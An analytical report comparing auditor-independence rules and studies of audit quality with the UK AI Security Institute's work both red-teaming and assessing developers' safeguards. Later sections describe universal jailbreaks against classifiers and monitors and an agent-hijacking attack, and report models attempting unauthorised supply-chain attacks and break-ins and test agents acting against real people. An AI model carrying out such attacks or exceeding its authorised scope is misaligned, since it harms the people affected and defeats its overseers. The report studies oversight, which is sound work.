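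Hohl also passed on a complaint from a company whose directors said the independence rules left them no choice of auditor. Only a few firms can audit a large multinational, and any that sell the company prohibited services must stop before they can take on the audit. This drawback of the ban gets worse as the number of capable firms shrinks.

The SEC's plan has three steps, according to the Center for Audit Quality's *Conversation with SEC Leaders* (2026). The staff will update their published answers to common questions, work with the PCAOB on its independence standards, and then possibly revise Rule 2-01. Hohl said the SEC would not propose a new rule before 2027. In May he had said of the PCAOB, "They don't need their own rules," according to Bloomberg Law's *Auditor Ethics Guidance Ready for a Refresh, SEC Official Says* (2026). He was talking about ethics rules the board had adopted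 as a temporary measure more than twenty years earlier. The board's power to add to the list of barred services comes from the Act, so the SEC cannot remove that power by changing its own rule.

*SEC audit rule rollback puts $400m in accounting fees at risk* (Umesh, September 2026) reports that accounting firms were trying to protect more than $400 million in fees that they could lose if the SEC eased rules written after Enron. The plan probably concerns checks that companies currently have to buy from their auditors, rather than limits on consulting, since weaker limits would bring the firms more fees.

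The PCAOB is changing faster than the independence rules. The SEC has appointed a new chair, retired EY auditor Demetrios Logothetis, and three other new members (JD Supra, *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB*). In January 2026 the SEC approved a budget of $362.1 million for the board, a cut of 9.4% (Center for Audit Quality, 2026). By August the board was planning to close its Office of the Investor Advocate (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*).

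The board has also proposed relaxing a new standard on how firms control the quality of their own work. One proposal would drop a requirement that firms auditing more than 100 listed companies build an external check into their governance, according to Gibson Dunn's *Accounting Firm Quarterly Update Q2 2026* (2026). The board concluded that the requirement was harder and more expensive to meet than it had expected. The SEC gave the standard final clearance in November, and it is due to take effect on 15 December 2026, according to CPA Practice Advisor (2026).

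Enforcement is also changing. Brattle's *Enforcement Activity Involving Auditors* (2025) described the first three quarters of 2025 as a transition at the SEC and the PCAOB, with new leaders and priorities. In July 2026 the PCAOB's staff narrowed when settlements name the company whose audit was at issue. According to Gibson Dunn, the staff will now generally recommend naming the company only if the case alleges a deficient audit and either there has been a public disclosure, finding or regulatory action related to the problem or a regulator plans to act publicly. An auditor could break the independence rules without any visible fault in the audit, and investors might then never learn which company's accounts were involved.

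In the summer of 2026, a former PCAOB member argued that Congress should transfer the board's powers to the SEC, partly because the board's inspectors were reporting more deficiencies while companies were correcting their accounts less often. Senator Elizabeth Warren instead pressed the board to strengthen its inspections and give particular attention to independence at audit firms with private equity owners.

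## Whether consulting for clients made audits worse

In 2001 US companies began to publish what they paid their auditors for audits and for other work. The Enron case had left open whether companies that bought more non-audit services from their auditors also had worse accounts, and researchers could now test this on thousands of companies. Most studies found no reliable difference. But nearly all of them measured fees, which are a better guide to an auditor's financial interest in a client than to whether the auditor was reviewing its own work. There is much stronger evidence that it matters who chooses and pays an assessor, and the best of it comes from an experiment with pollution auditors in India.

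### Fees and managed earnings

*The relation between auditors' fees for nonaudit services and earnings management* (Frankel, Johnson and Nelson, 2002) used the first of these disclosures, from 3,074 companies that filed between February and June 2001. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Effect of Nonaudit Fees on Accounting Practices*, more than 95% of the companies had bought non-audit services from their auditor, and the average company spent about half of its auditor fees on them. That share was far above the SEC's earlier figure of about a quarter, probably in part because the new disclosures counted all work outside the audit.

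Frankel and colleagues looked for signs of earnings management, which means timing or classifying items so that profits look better or smoother, often without breaking any accounting rule. One sign is a profit that exactly meets the analysts' average forecast or beats it by a cent a share. If analysts expect 50 cents and a company is heading for 49, its managers may find the extra cent by recording a sale early. Companies with high non-audit fees met the forecast or beat it by a cent more often than other companies, and fell just short less often. When companies were ranked by non-audit services' share of fees, a typical company's chance of meeting or just beating the forecast was 8% higher in the top quarter of the sample than that of an otherwise similar company in the bottom quarter.

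The other sign was unusual accruals. An accrual records income or a cost in a different period from the cash, as when a company books a sale in December and the customer pays in February. Researchers use a model to predict a company's normal accruals and call the unexplained remainder "discretionary". Companies that bought more non-audit services had larger discretionary accruals, while companies that paid more for the audit itself had smaller ones. If that is right, the trouble came from consulting fees rather than the client's total spending. A third test, on whether companies reported a slight rise over the previous year's profit, showed no link with non-audit fees. Nelson attributed this to investors at the time caring more about forecasts.

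Ashbaugh, LaFond and Mayhew (2003) challenged these results in *Do Nonaudit Services Compromise Auditor Independence?*, using a similar sample of 3,170 companies. They objected mainly that accruals depend on a company's performance. A fast-growing company records a lot of revenue before its customers pay, and it may also need more consultants, so growth can look like manipulation in a simple model. After they adjusted for performance, the share of fees going to non-audit work was related only to accruals that lowered reported profit. They also found no significant link between fees and meeting analysts' forecasts, and concluded that the original findings were "sensitive to research design choices".

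Accruals that lower profit can also be a problem, although the usual worry is that auditors let managers inflate it. A company can take an unnecessarily large charge in a good year and reverse it later to improve a bad one, a practice known as "cookie jar" accounting. The remaining link is therefore not completely reassuring, but it is much weaker than the one Frankel and colleagues reported.

### Warnings of failure and corrected accounts

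Accruals are an indirect measure of audit quality, so other researchers have used events that are easier to interpret, such as going-concern warnings. An auditor gives this warning when it has substantial doubt that a client can stay in business. Managers dread the warning because it can frighten lenders, so an auditor that wanted to please managers would be reluctant to give it. DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) studied 1,158 companies, of which 96 received a first warning. They found no association between whether the auditor gave a warning and its non-audit fees, audit fees, total fees or the client's importance to it, according to Romano (2005), in *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance*. But an auditor that gives no warning about a company that then collapses can expect lawsuits and bad publicity. Auditors may therefore resist pressure from managers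 over these warnings and still yield to it on less visible questions.

Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz (2004) came closest to testing the ban itself, because they separated fees by type of service. They studied restatements, which are corrections to accounts a company has already published. Their data covered 1995 to 2000, with 432 annual sets of fees from companies that restated and 512 from companies that did not. Fees for the services that Congress later banned were not associated with restatements. Companies that paid their auditor more for tax services, which remain legal, restated less often. Companies that paid more for the audit, or for miscellaneous services whose status under the ban is unclear, restated more often. All these associations disappeared when the researchers compared matched pairs of companies.

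The Enron case also raised the possibility that an auditor's local office gives in to any client whose fees it depends on, whether those fees are for auditing or consulting. Reynolds and Francis (2001) tested this on 6,747 clients of 499 offices of the big five firms. An office's larger clients, measured by their share of all its clients' sales, had lower accruals, and in some tests they received more going-concern warnings. On average, offices seem to have been stricter with the clients they depended on most, perhaps because a scandal at one of those clients would hurt them most. Andersen's Houston office may have been an exception, which would make Enron a poor guide to what auditors usually do.

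### Romano's review and the replies to it

Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, collected 25 studies of non-audit services and audit quality. Fifteen found no connection, and another found none among clients of the big five firms. Three found that non-audit services improved audits. Five found that they made audits worse, and a sixth found this in only one of several versions of its analysis. Romano concluded that the ban was "an exercise in legislating away a nonproblem" and that Congress had ignored research available at the time. She proposed making the ban optional for companies.

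Romano also cited a 2000 field review by the Panel on Audit Effectiveness, which the accounting profession's oversight body had set up at Levitt's request. The panel's reviewers examined 126 audits in depth. In 37 of them, the audit firm had also sold the client a non-audit service other than tax work. The reviewers found no case where this had damaged the audit, and judged that it had made the audit more effective in a quarter of the cases. This is useful evidence against the idea that consulting routinely ruins audits, but the sample is small. Even if one in 20 such audits were compromised, a random sample of 37 would include no compromised audits about 15% of the time.

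Counting studies can also make the evidence look more independent than it is. About half of the 25 relied on American fee data from 2000 to 2002, and several re-analysed Frankel and colleagues' work. Romano discounted the other unfavourable studies partly because nobody had retested them and the most prominent one had not held up when retested, but retesting might have confirmed them. One of these studies, by Ferguson and colleagues, covered 610 British companies and did not depend on accruals alone. Companies that bought more non-audit services were also more likely to have their accounts publicly criticised or officially investigated, and to have to restate or adjust them.

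An average can also hide a problem that affects only some companies. Larcker and Richardson (2004) found no general link between fees and accruals among 3,424 companies, but did find one in a group with weak corporate governance that made up 8.5% of the sample. Bajaj and colleagues compared 100 companies that shareholders had sued over their accounting with 100 similar companies. They found no overall difference in fees, but among the 33 pairs with the largest falls in share price, the sued companies had paid their auditors more for non-audit work. These two results are only suggestive, because researchers who divide a sample often enough will find some group that fits the theory, but they fit the common-sense view that consulting fees are most dangerous where the board doesn't supervise the auditor.

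Spence and Prentice (2007) wrote the main reply to Romano, *Sarbanes-Oxley as Quack Corporate Governance*. According to Bainbridge (2011), in *Quack Corporate Governance Round II*, they disputed the claim that the ban and three other parts of the Act had no support in academic research. Bainbridge sided with Romano on the weight of the evidence about non-audit services.

*Corporate Governance Changes* (Clark 2005) sets out three arguments that a defender of the ban might make. First, the studies overwhelmingly used data from before the ban, when an auditor could be lax with a client in the hope of winning its consulting work later. Second, most studies found no benefit from combining the two kinds of work, so separating them should do little harm. Third, companies and accounting firms had adjusted to the ban and showed little desire to go back. Clark called all three "rather feeble" given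 the evidence. That seems fair for the second and third, which show at most that the ban does little harm. The first is more serious because, if it is right, the studies were comparing the wrong companies.

### Why comparing fees can mislead

Suppose an auditor goes easy on one company to keep a consulting contract, and equally easy on another in the hope of winning one. A researcher would treat the second audit as independent because that company had bought no consulting. The researcher would then find both sets of accounts equally bad and conclude that consulting made no difference. To detect the effect, a study would have to measure what auditors expected to earn in the future, which cannot be read from current fees. The ban also made the question harder to study, because researchers can no longer compare listed companies that buy the prohibited services from their auditor with those that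 do not.

Companies also choose their auditors and decide what to buy from them. A well-run company may give its auditor extra work because its directors know the auditor is good. Its accounts would be better than average anyway, which could hide some harm from the extra work. Complexity can bias the result in the opposite direction. A group with subsidiaries in 40 countries needs a more expensive audit, buys more advice and makes more mistakes, so its fees and errors would rise together even if its auditor were impartial. This may be why Kinney and colleagues found more restatements among companies with high audit fees.

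Bad audits are also hard to observe. A 2004 study by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, which Clark cites, looked at how frauds that caused losses of $1 million or more were discovered. External audits uncovered 16.4% of them and tips uncovered 42.6%. Auditors with no conflict of interest evidently miss a lot of fraud too, so a missed fraud doesn't show that the auditor was biased. And if an auditor misses an error that nobody else finds, the company never restates its accounts and researchers count the audit as a good one.

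### Whether advising a client improves the audit

Accounting firms have long argued that advisory work makes them better auditors. A firm that has handled a company's taxes knows where the company books its profits and which transactions are unusual, so it should know where to look for errors. Nelson, whose study found harm on average, said that this "knowledge transfer" may well happen and that the study could not rule it out.

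Some results fit the argument. Kinney and colleagues found fewer restatements among companies that bought more tax services from their auditor, but not in their matched pairs. Antle and colleagues (2002), using British and American data and a method that allowed for fees and accruals influencing each other, found that higher non-audit fees went with lower discretionary accruals. The panel's reviewers thought they had seen the benefit directly in about nine audits.

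But these results could have another cause. To show how a non-audit service might help, Romano gives the example of a client that hires its auditor to install an inventory control system. If the system works, the company keeps better records and its accruals look more normal, even if the audit is no better than before. Another firm could have installed the same system with the same effect, and the auditor could then have tested it without judging its own work. The argument for letting the auditor install it depends on the auditor learning something it would not have learned from the audit, and measures of the quality of the accounts cannot separate the benefit of that knowledge from the benefit of the system.

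### How investors reacted

These studies mostly concern independence in fact, and fewer have looked at independence in appearance. Frankel and colleagues found that companies with larger non-audit fees than expected tended to do worse than their peers on the stock market on the day they disclosed the fees. They regarded this as "modest evidence" that investors wanted compensation for the risk of a poor audit. Ashbaugh and colleagues also tested the market's reaction and got different results. The Panel on Audit Effectiveness found no audits that non-audit services had damaged, but it noted that "many people" worried about those services.

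### The Gujarat trial

The fee studies were limited to arrangements that companies and auditors had chosen for themselves. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested the effects of changing the arrangements, using a two-year randomised trial with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat.

Since 1996, Gujarat's High Court had required highly polluting factories to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured air and water pollution, recommended improvements and sent a report to the factory and the regulator. To keep auditors independent, the rules required the regulator to recertify them every two years, allowed it to strike off those who filed false reports, and barred firms from auditing the same factory for more than three years in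 a row. But each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Factories reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480), while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000. At those prices, some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

The trial covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers left about half of them under the old system and made four changes for the rest:

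- They assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- They paid the auditors from a central fund, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees in the first year.
- They sent engineering colleges to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, unannounced and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, they paid auditors according to how closely their readings matched the colleges' readings. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

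Near the end of the second year, the colleges also checked a sample of factories under the old system, without telling the auditors in advance. Auditors had reported that 7% of these factories were over the legal limit for airborne particles and 73% were just below it. The colleges found that 59% were over the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors had reported about 85% of readings as within the limits, while the colleges found about 56%.

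The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, from 29 percentage points to around 5. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report that a reading was within the limit when the researchers had assigned it to the factory than when the factory had hired it, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones. But auditors under the new system still reported 39% of particle readings as just below the limit, compared with 14% in the colleges' checks.

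Factories under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audit, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other factories. Almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the regulator, which ordered or threatened closure or disconnection in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit. The size of the average reduction is uncertain, because it falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers cap the most extreme readings.

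The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the trial cannot establish how much each one contributed, though two results offer clues. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when accuracy began to affect pay. When the colleges checked an auditor's work at a factory under the old system, that auditor's later reports on factories under that system became more accurate. Duflo and colleagues doubt that higher pay would have done much without the checks, since auditors could have kept the extra money or passed it back to the factories. They also doubt that checks would have been enough while factories could still shop for a lenient auditor.

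Unlike Gujarat's pollution auditors, financial auditors need a long time to learn a client's books, so assigning a new one every year would be expensive, and the biggest accounting firms have valuable reputations to lose. But Duflo and colleagues cite evidence from credit rating agencies that suggests the problem is not confined to small firms in weakly policed markets. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the first agency probably had more business at stake. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, reviewed audit systems in fields including finance, health and the environment, and also counted independent selection and payment of auditors among the most important features.

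### What the evidence supports for each kind of bias

There is strong reason to worry about self-interest when the assessed party chooses and pays the assessor. Gujarat's auditors were professionally qualified and formally faced severe penalties, but they still reported what their clients wanted. There is much less support for the narrower claim behind the American ban, that consulting fees corrupt an auditor who already depends on the client for audit fees. If consulting fees had a large and general effect on American audits, the studies from around 2000 would probably have found it more consistently. They could easily have missed a smaller effect, or one limited to badly governed companies.

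The effect of self-review on audits has hardly been tested. A company might pay its auditor $5 million for tax advice that doesn't affect the audited figures, while another pays $200,000 for a ledger system that produces all of them. A study based on total fees would rate the first auditor as more compromised, although only the second is checking its own work. Kinney and colleagues avoided this problem by examining types of service separately, but restatements are a poor way to detect self-review. If an auditor overlooks a flaw in a system its own firm designed, the accounts may never be restated, and the study would then count them as sound. The lack of a link between restatements and the banned services is therefore weak evidence that self-review is harmless. The case against self-review still rests mainly on reasoning and on individual failures such as Enron.

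Gujarat's experience suggests that limiting how long an auditor may serve, to keep auditors from becoming too familiar with clients, is not enough to prevent false reporting. It continued under the three-year limit while factories could choose the next auditor. The trial made new assignments each year, which may have helped, but the effect of doing so cannot be separated from that of the other changes.

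*Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore, 2002), which Duflo and colleagues cite, suggests that auditors who are deeply involved in a client's interests find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial. If so, honest auditors would be biased without knowing it, and the threat of punishment would do little to correct them. The Gujarat auditors did respond to incentives, but many of them had apparently been inventing readings, which people do knowingly. They also spent only about three days a year at each factory. A test for unconscious bias would need auditors who had worked closely with a client for months and sincerely believed they were judging it fairly.

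## What institutes have done for the companies they assess

AISI's testers have spent months working with developers' engineers on safeguards that AISI also assesses. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published in October 2024, lists both roles among the benefits of outside evaluation. The first is checking what companies claim about their models. AISI argued that outside evaluators often have legitimacy because of their "independence and absence of conflicts of interest", and that they support public confidence by removing "real or perceived conflicts or biases". The second is improving safety by "acting as a constructive partner to frontier AI developers". A developer could, for example, strengthen its safeguards after learning which attacks had beaten them.

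AISI declined to certify systems as safe because it thought the science was too young. But its claim about conflicts of interest closely resembles the auditing standard of independence in fact and in appearance.

Over the next two months, AISI appeared in public mainly as an assessor. It and its US counterpart published joint pre-deployment evaluations of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and OpenAI's o1 in December. In September 2025, the public learned much more about its role as a partner.

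### Testing and repair at OpenAI

On 12 September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of their work with the two institutes. AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* is only a few paragraphs long. AISI wrote that the work was meant to give governments a better understanding of AI's risks and to help leading developers make their systems more secure. It referred readers to the companies' websites for details, leaving the developers to explain what AISI had found wrong with their products.

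According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), AISI began red-teaming the company's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025. The work continued through the July release of ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a computer for its user, and the August release of GPT-5. AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and AISI attacked it again. The two teams met about once a week. The testers were looking for universal jailbreaks, which are single attacks that get a model to answer many different forbidden requests.

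OpenAI gave AISI unreleased safeguards, models with some protections removed, and its internal policy guidance on biological misuse. It also let AISI's testers read the reasoning of the AI monitors that check for misuse, and switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. Real attackers have none of these advantages, so AISI could find weaknesses that most of them would miss.

AISI wrote more than a dozen detailed reports on the weaknesses it found. OpenAI responded to some weaknesses with engineering fixes and to others by correcting its policy enforcement or retraining its classifiers, the models that detect forbidden content. It also used a set of AISI's universal jailbreaks to improve its monitors and measure the improvement. OpenAI did not publish the reports or say whether any of the weaknesses remained.

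OpenAI then reported AISI's view that the safeguards of the full system "were substantially strengthened over the course of the collaboration", meaning that they were better in August than in May. This is probably the clearest public example of an institute giving a favourable opinion of safeguards it had helped to improve. Near the end of the work, universal attacks on the full system required sophisticated techniques and set off many warning flags while the testers were developing them. OpenAI concluded that its monitoring would probably catch anyone who tried to develop such an attack, and that the person would eventually lose their account.

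OpenAI's wording makes it hard to tell where AISI's opinion ends and OpenAI's own conclusion begins. AISI did not repeat the opinion in its September post, and its blog lists no separate assessment of the repaired safeguards among posts up to 26 October 2026.

CAISI's work for OpenAI was closer to ordinary security testing. CAISI used early access to ChatGPT Agent to learn how the system was built, then red-teamed it after release. It found two new security flaws and at first thought that attackers could not use them. It then combined them with an attack that hijacks the AI agent, which worked about half the time. An attacker could have taken control of the computer systems the agent was using in that session and impersonated the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of CAISI's report but did not say whether CAISI tested the fix.

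### Anthropic's filters and its risk methods

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a broader collaboration with the institutes. It began with consultations and grew over about a year into continuing access to systems at various stages of development. Each institute tested several versions of Constitutional Classifiers, a defence that detects and blocks jailbreaks, on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before their release. The testers found weaknesses before and after release. Anthropic patched some of them one at a time, but one universal jailbreak led it to restructure the safeguard completely.

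At critical times the teams were in daily contact. Anthropic gave the testers its safeguard designs, a record of known vulnerabilities and its classifiers' scores, which helped them refine their attacks.

The institutes also advised Anthropic on how it judges risk. Their staff commented on how much evidence its claims needed, how it monitored models after release and how quickly it could respond to problems. They identified where it might need more evidence for its threat models, which describe how someone could use a model to cause harm. This advice could affect more than one filter, because a developer uses its methods for judging risk to decide whether its filters are good enough.

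Anthropic itself said the institutes' work had "materially improved the security of our systems." It reported no overall verdict from either institute, and it did not say how many weaknesses they had found or whether it had fixed them all.

Both companies described the institutes as finding weaknesses and company engineers as fixing them. Neither credited institute staff with designing or building a safeguard. But OpenAI also wrote that AISI worked directly with its technical teams to "better understand and address specific issues", and Anthropic wrote that testers could "evaluate and iterate on protection systems before they went live". Those phrases could describe anything from repeated testing to joint design, and the difference matters a great deal under the audit rule.

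AISI continued to work with Anthropic in other ways that autumn. On 9 October it published joint research with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute on data poisoning, the planting of harmful material in the text a model learns from. On 26 November it published its evaluations of whether three Anthropic models would act against their users' or developer's intentions. One was Opus 4.1, whose classifiers the institutes had tested for Anthropic before release. Within eleven weeks, AISI had therefore reported on its own blog that it had advised Anthropic, done research with it and assessed its models.

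### Research agreements and a grant

In December 2025 AISI signed a research agreement with Google DeepMind, whose models it was already testing. In *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind*, AISI promised shared data and ideas, joint publications and dedicated work between the two teams. One of the first topics was how to monitor the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Writing for DeepMind in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*, Isaac and Larter (2025) described the work as "foundational security and safety research", which suggests it is further from current products than the repairs at OpenAI were.

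Jeremy Kahn of Fortune asked DeepMind whether AISI could stay objective about a partner's models. William Isaac of DeepMind did not answer directly (Kahn, 2025, *Google DeepMind agrees to sweeping partnership with U.K. government*). He said that the research was "a separate kind of relationship from other points of interaction", that it concerned future questions rather than present models, that the researchers would publish their results, and that no money would change hands. AISI's announcement did not discuss the institute's independence.

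The research agreement was part of a wider deal between Google DeepMind and AISI's parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Under DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025), the company will give AISI "priority technical access" to its most advanced models. The memorandum lasts 36 months and is not legally binding. It also covers plans to explore a version of Google's Gemini for government departments and to develop another for England's national curriculum. AISI therefore assesses a company whose products its parent department hopes to use.

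The memorandum mentions conflicts of interest only in connection with government purchasing. The parties say they do not intend to do anything that could create a conflict in future procurement. The memorandum has no similar term for AISI's assessments of DeepMind's models.

Microsoft signed agreements with both AISI and CAISI in May 2026. AISI's *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety* describes joint work on methods for evaluating dangerous capabilities and the effectiveness of safeguards. According to Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*, the agreements also cover testing Microsoft's advanced models and assessing their safeguards. Microsoft may therefore help develop the methods the institutes use to judge its products. CAISI's director, Chris Fall, nevertheless called the institute's work "independent, rigorous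 measurement science", as quoted in ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing*. AISI's announcement included no terms on who decides what to publish or how AISI would keep joint research separate from assessment.

Developers have also funded a programme that AISI runs. In February 2026 OpenAI contributed about £5.6 million to AISI's Alignment Project, which funds research on keeping advanced AI under human control, according to Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026). This was about a fifth of the total of just over £27 million, which supported 60 projects in eight countries. Microsoft gave further support. The project makes grants to researchers, and OpenAI's contribution was not a fee for testing, but AISI now has a financial connection with companies it assesses.

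### Safeguard results since the collaborations

Some later safeguard results were much less flattering to developers. In April 2026 OpenAI published a system card for GPT-5.5, its own report on the model's abilities, risks and protections. OpenAI disclosed that AISI's experts had needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak against the model's safeguards on malicious hacking. The attack worked on every malicious request in the test. OpenAI then made several changes, but the version it gave AISI had a configuration problem, so AISI could not verify whether the final safeguards worked.

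OpenAI released the model without that check. The company reported that the final version blocked every serious hacking jailbreak that its other outside red-teaming campaigns had found and verified. As in 2025, AISI found a weakness and the developer made repairs, but AISI gave no favourable opinion at the end. OpenAI's passage on the test does not mention AISI's earlier work on the company's biological safeguards.

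OpenAI supplied the malicious requests for the GPT-5.5 test. In 2025, the testers also worked with OpenAI's definition of biological misuse, and Anthropic gave them its lists of prohibited requests and its criteria for judging the answers. AISI's 2024 statement listed the choice of which risks to evaluate as one source of outside evaluators' legitimacy. A developer's list is a sensible basis for testing whether a safeguard does what the developer intends, but testers who keep to that list will not discover that it omits something dangerous.

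AISI has also published critical findings itself. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, said that AISI had found vulnerabilities in every system it had tested. The report also described progress, citing a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. The report's summary names neither model, so its readers cannot tell whether AISI had helped to strengthen the safeguards on the better-protected one.

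Two months later AISI published an automated method for creating universal jailbreaks against what it called "the best defended systems". In July 2026 it reported early lessons from red-teaming the monitors that leading AI companies use internally. These posts are evidence that AISI does not hide weaknesses in safeguards, although general findings embarrass a company less than findings that name it.

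AISI disclosed its help to OpenAI and Anthropic in the September 2025 post. But its blog lists partnerships and assessments as separate posts, and judging by their titles and summaries, none is a running record of which safeguards AISI has worked on and for whom.

### What AISI has published about named models

AISI's main 2026 assessments of named models cover hacking ability and unauthorised behaviour. AISI published them itself, releasing the one on Kimi K3 jointly with CAISI.

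| Published in 2026 | Model and developer | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | First model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network |
| Spring | GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | Second model to complete one of AISI's multi-step attack simulations |
| July | Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | Weaker at hacking than the leading closed US models |
| September | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | In simulations, more frequent unauthorised attacks through the software supply chain than earlier OpenAI models |
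| December | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | Broke into AISI's hardest test network in every completed run |

The September finding comes closest to contradicting a developer. In *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra its "most aligned model to date", meaning the one that most reliably acts as intended. In one of OpenAI's tests, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into surrounding security systems in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. Two days later, in *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI added that Astra was better at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope.

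On 28 September AISI reported that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than previous OpenAI models. These attacks tamper with software that other people trust and install. Both results could be correct, because the tests put the models in different situations and OpenAI's claim covered many kinds of behaviour. But anyone relying on OpenAI's general claim would have wanted to know about the exception. AISI published it about a year after disclosing its close work with OpenAI, and seven months after the company's grant. However, the finding concerned the model's behaviour rather than a safeguard that AISI was known to have helped repair.

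AISI has also been open about its own failures. In 2026 it disclosed that AI agents in one of its routine hacking tests had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations. In October it published an analysis of why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack in that incident, which was awkward for both AISI and Anthropic.

In December AISI agreed with OpenAI on a different question, Astra's hacking ability. OpenAI had rated Astra "Critical" for hacking in September, the first time it had given any model that rating, and it gave GPT-6.2 Astra the same rating at its launch in November. Under OpenAI's own rules for dangerous capabilities, a model is "Critical" if, for example, it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

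AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports tests on a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI said the results supported OpenAI's view that both models met the "Critical" threshold. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, before its launch, so the results could have informed that model's rating. OpenAI had announced GPT-6 Astra's rating three months before AISI published, so the results came too late to inform it.

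A "Critical" rating advertises a model's power, but under OpenAI's rules it also requires stronger safeguards during development and before release. In September OpenAI judged that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". A minister or a hospital would probably care more about that claim than about the rating, but AISI's December results cannot confirm or refute it, because AISI ran the tests with the models' hacking safeguards switched off.

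## Applying the audit principles to an institute's safeguard work

An accounting firm may test a client's payment controls but may not design them, even if one contract covers both jobs. Applying the audit rules to AISI's 2025 work with OpenAI therefore starts with dividing that work into separate acts. An institute might find a weakness, report it, suggest a repair, choose the repair and retest the safeguard. It might also supply the attacks a developer uses to measure progress, advise on what evidence a risk argument needs, and state publicly that the safeguards have improved.

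According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), AISI found weaknesses, reported them, retested the safeguards, supplied attacks for measurement and gave its view of the result. OpenAI did not say whether AISI suggested repairs or had a say in choosing them. Only Anthropic mentioned advice on evidence, in its account of its work with the institutes.

### Translating the test for self-review

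In safeguard work, a safeguard, or the developer's argument that its safeguards are good enough, corresponds to a company's accounts. The developer's engineers and executives correspond to the company's managers, and any assessment that outsiders rely on corresponds to the audit.

IESBA's *Revisions to the Non-Assurance Services Provisions of the Code* (2021) sets a more exact test for self-review than the American rule does. Before an audit firm sells a client another service, it must consider whether the results could affect the accounts, or the controls behind them, on which it will give an opinion. It must also consider whether the audit team could then have to evaluate or rely on judgements the firm made while providing the service. If both could happen at a listed company, or another company in which the public has a large stake, the firm must normally refuse the work. The code makes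 an exception for advice that arises during the audit, as long as the firm does not take over management's responsibilities.

IESBA's *Revised Non-Assurance Services Provisions of the Code* (2022), a set of staff answers to questions about the code, explains that even a remote risk of self-review counts, and that a firm can't justify the work by arguing that it would have little effect on the accounts.

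AISI's work for OpenAI meets the first condition, because OpenAI changed its safeguards in response to AISI's reports and AISI then gave a view on those safeguards. It probably also meets the second, because AISI had to rely at least partly on its own earlier judgement of which weaknesses mattered when it concluded that the safeguards had improved.

Both conditions require an assessment. If AISI had helped OpenAI repair a filter and never reported on the filter to anyone else, there would have been no self-review. Working on one safeguard also does not disqualify AISI from assessing the developer's other safeguards or how its models behave.

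### The eight acts and the four principles

The table rates how far each act conflicts with the SEC's four principles. The ratings are judgements, and several depend on facts that neither AISI nor OpenAI has published.

| Act | Mutual or conflicting interest | Reviewing one's own work | Acting as management | Acting as an advocate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a weakness | Low: testers gain credit by breaking the safeguard | Low at first: AISI has not yet influenced the safeguard | Low: a test decides nothing for the developer | Low: the finding counts against the developer |
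| Reporting it | Low: AISI has nothing invested in the flawed version | Low: the report describes the developer's work | Low: the developer decides how to respond | Low: a private list of faults promotes nobody |
| Suggesting a repair | Some: AISI will want its suggestion to work | Some, and more if the advice is detailed: a retest would judge AISI's idea | Low if the developer can refuse: the decision is still its own | Low: AISI is advising the developer, not speaking for it |
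| Choosing or designing the repair | High: if the repair failed, AISI would have failed too | High: a retest would judge AISI's own design | High: decisions about the product belong to the developer | Low: designing a repair is different from defending it in public |
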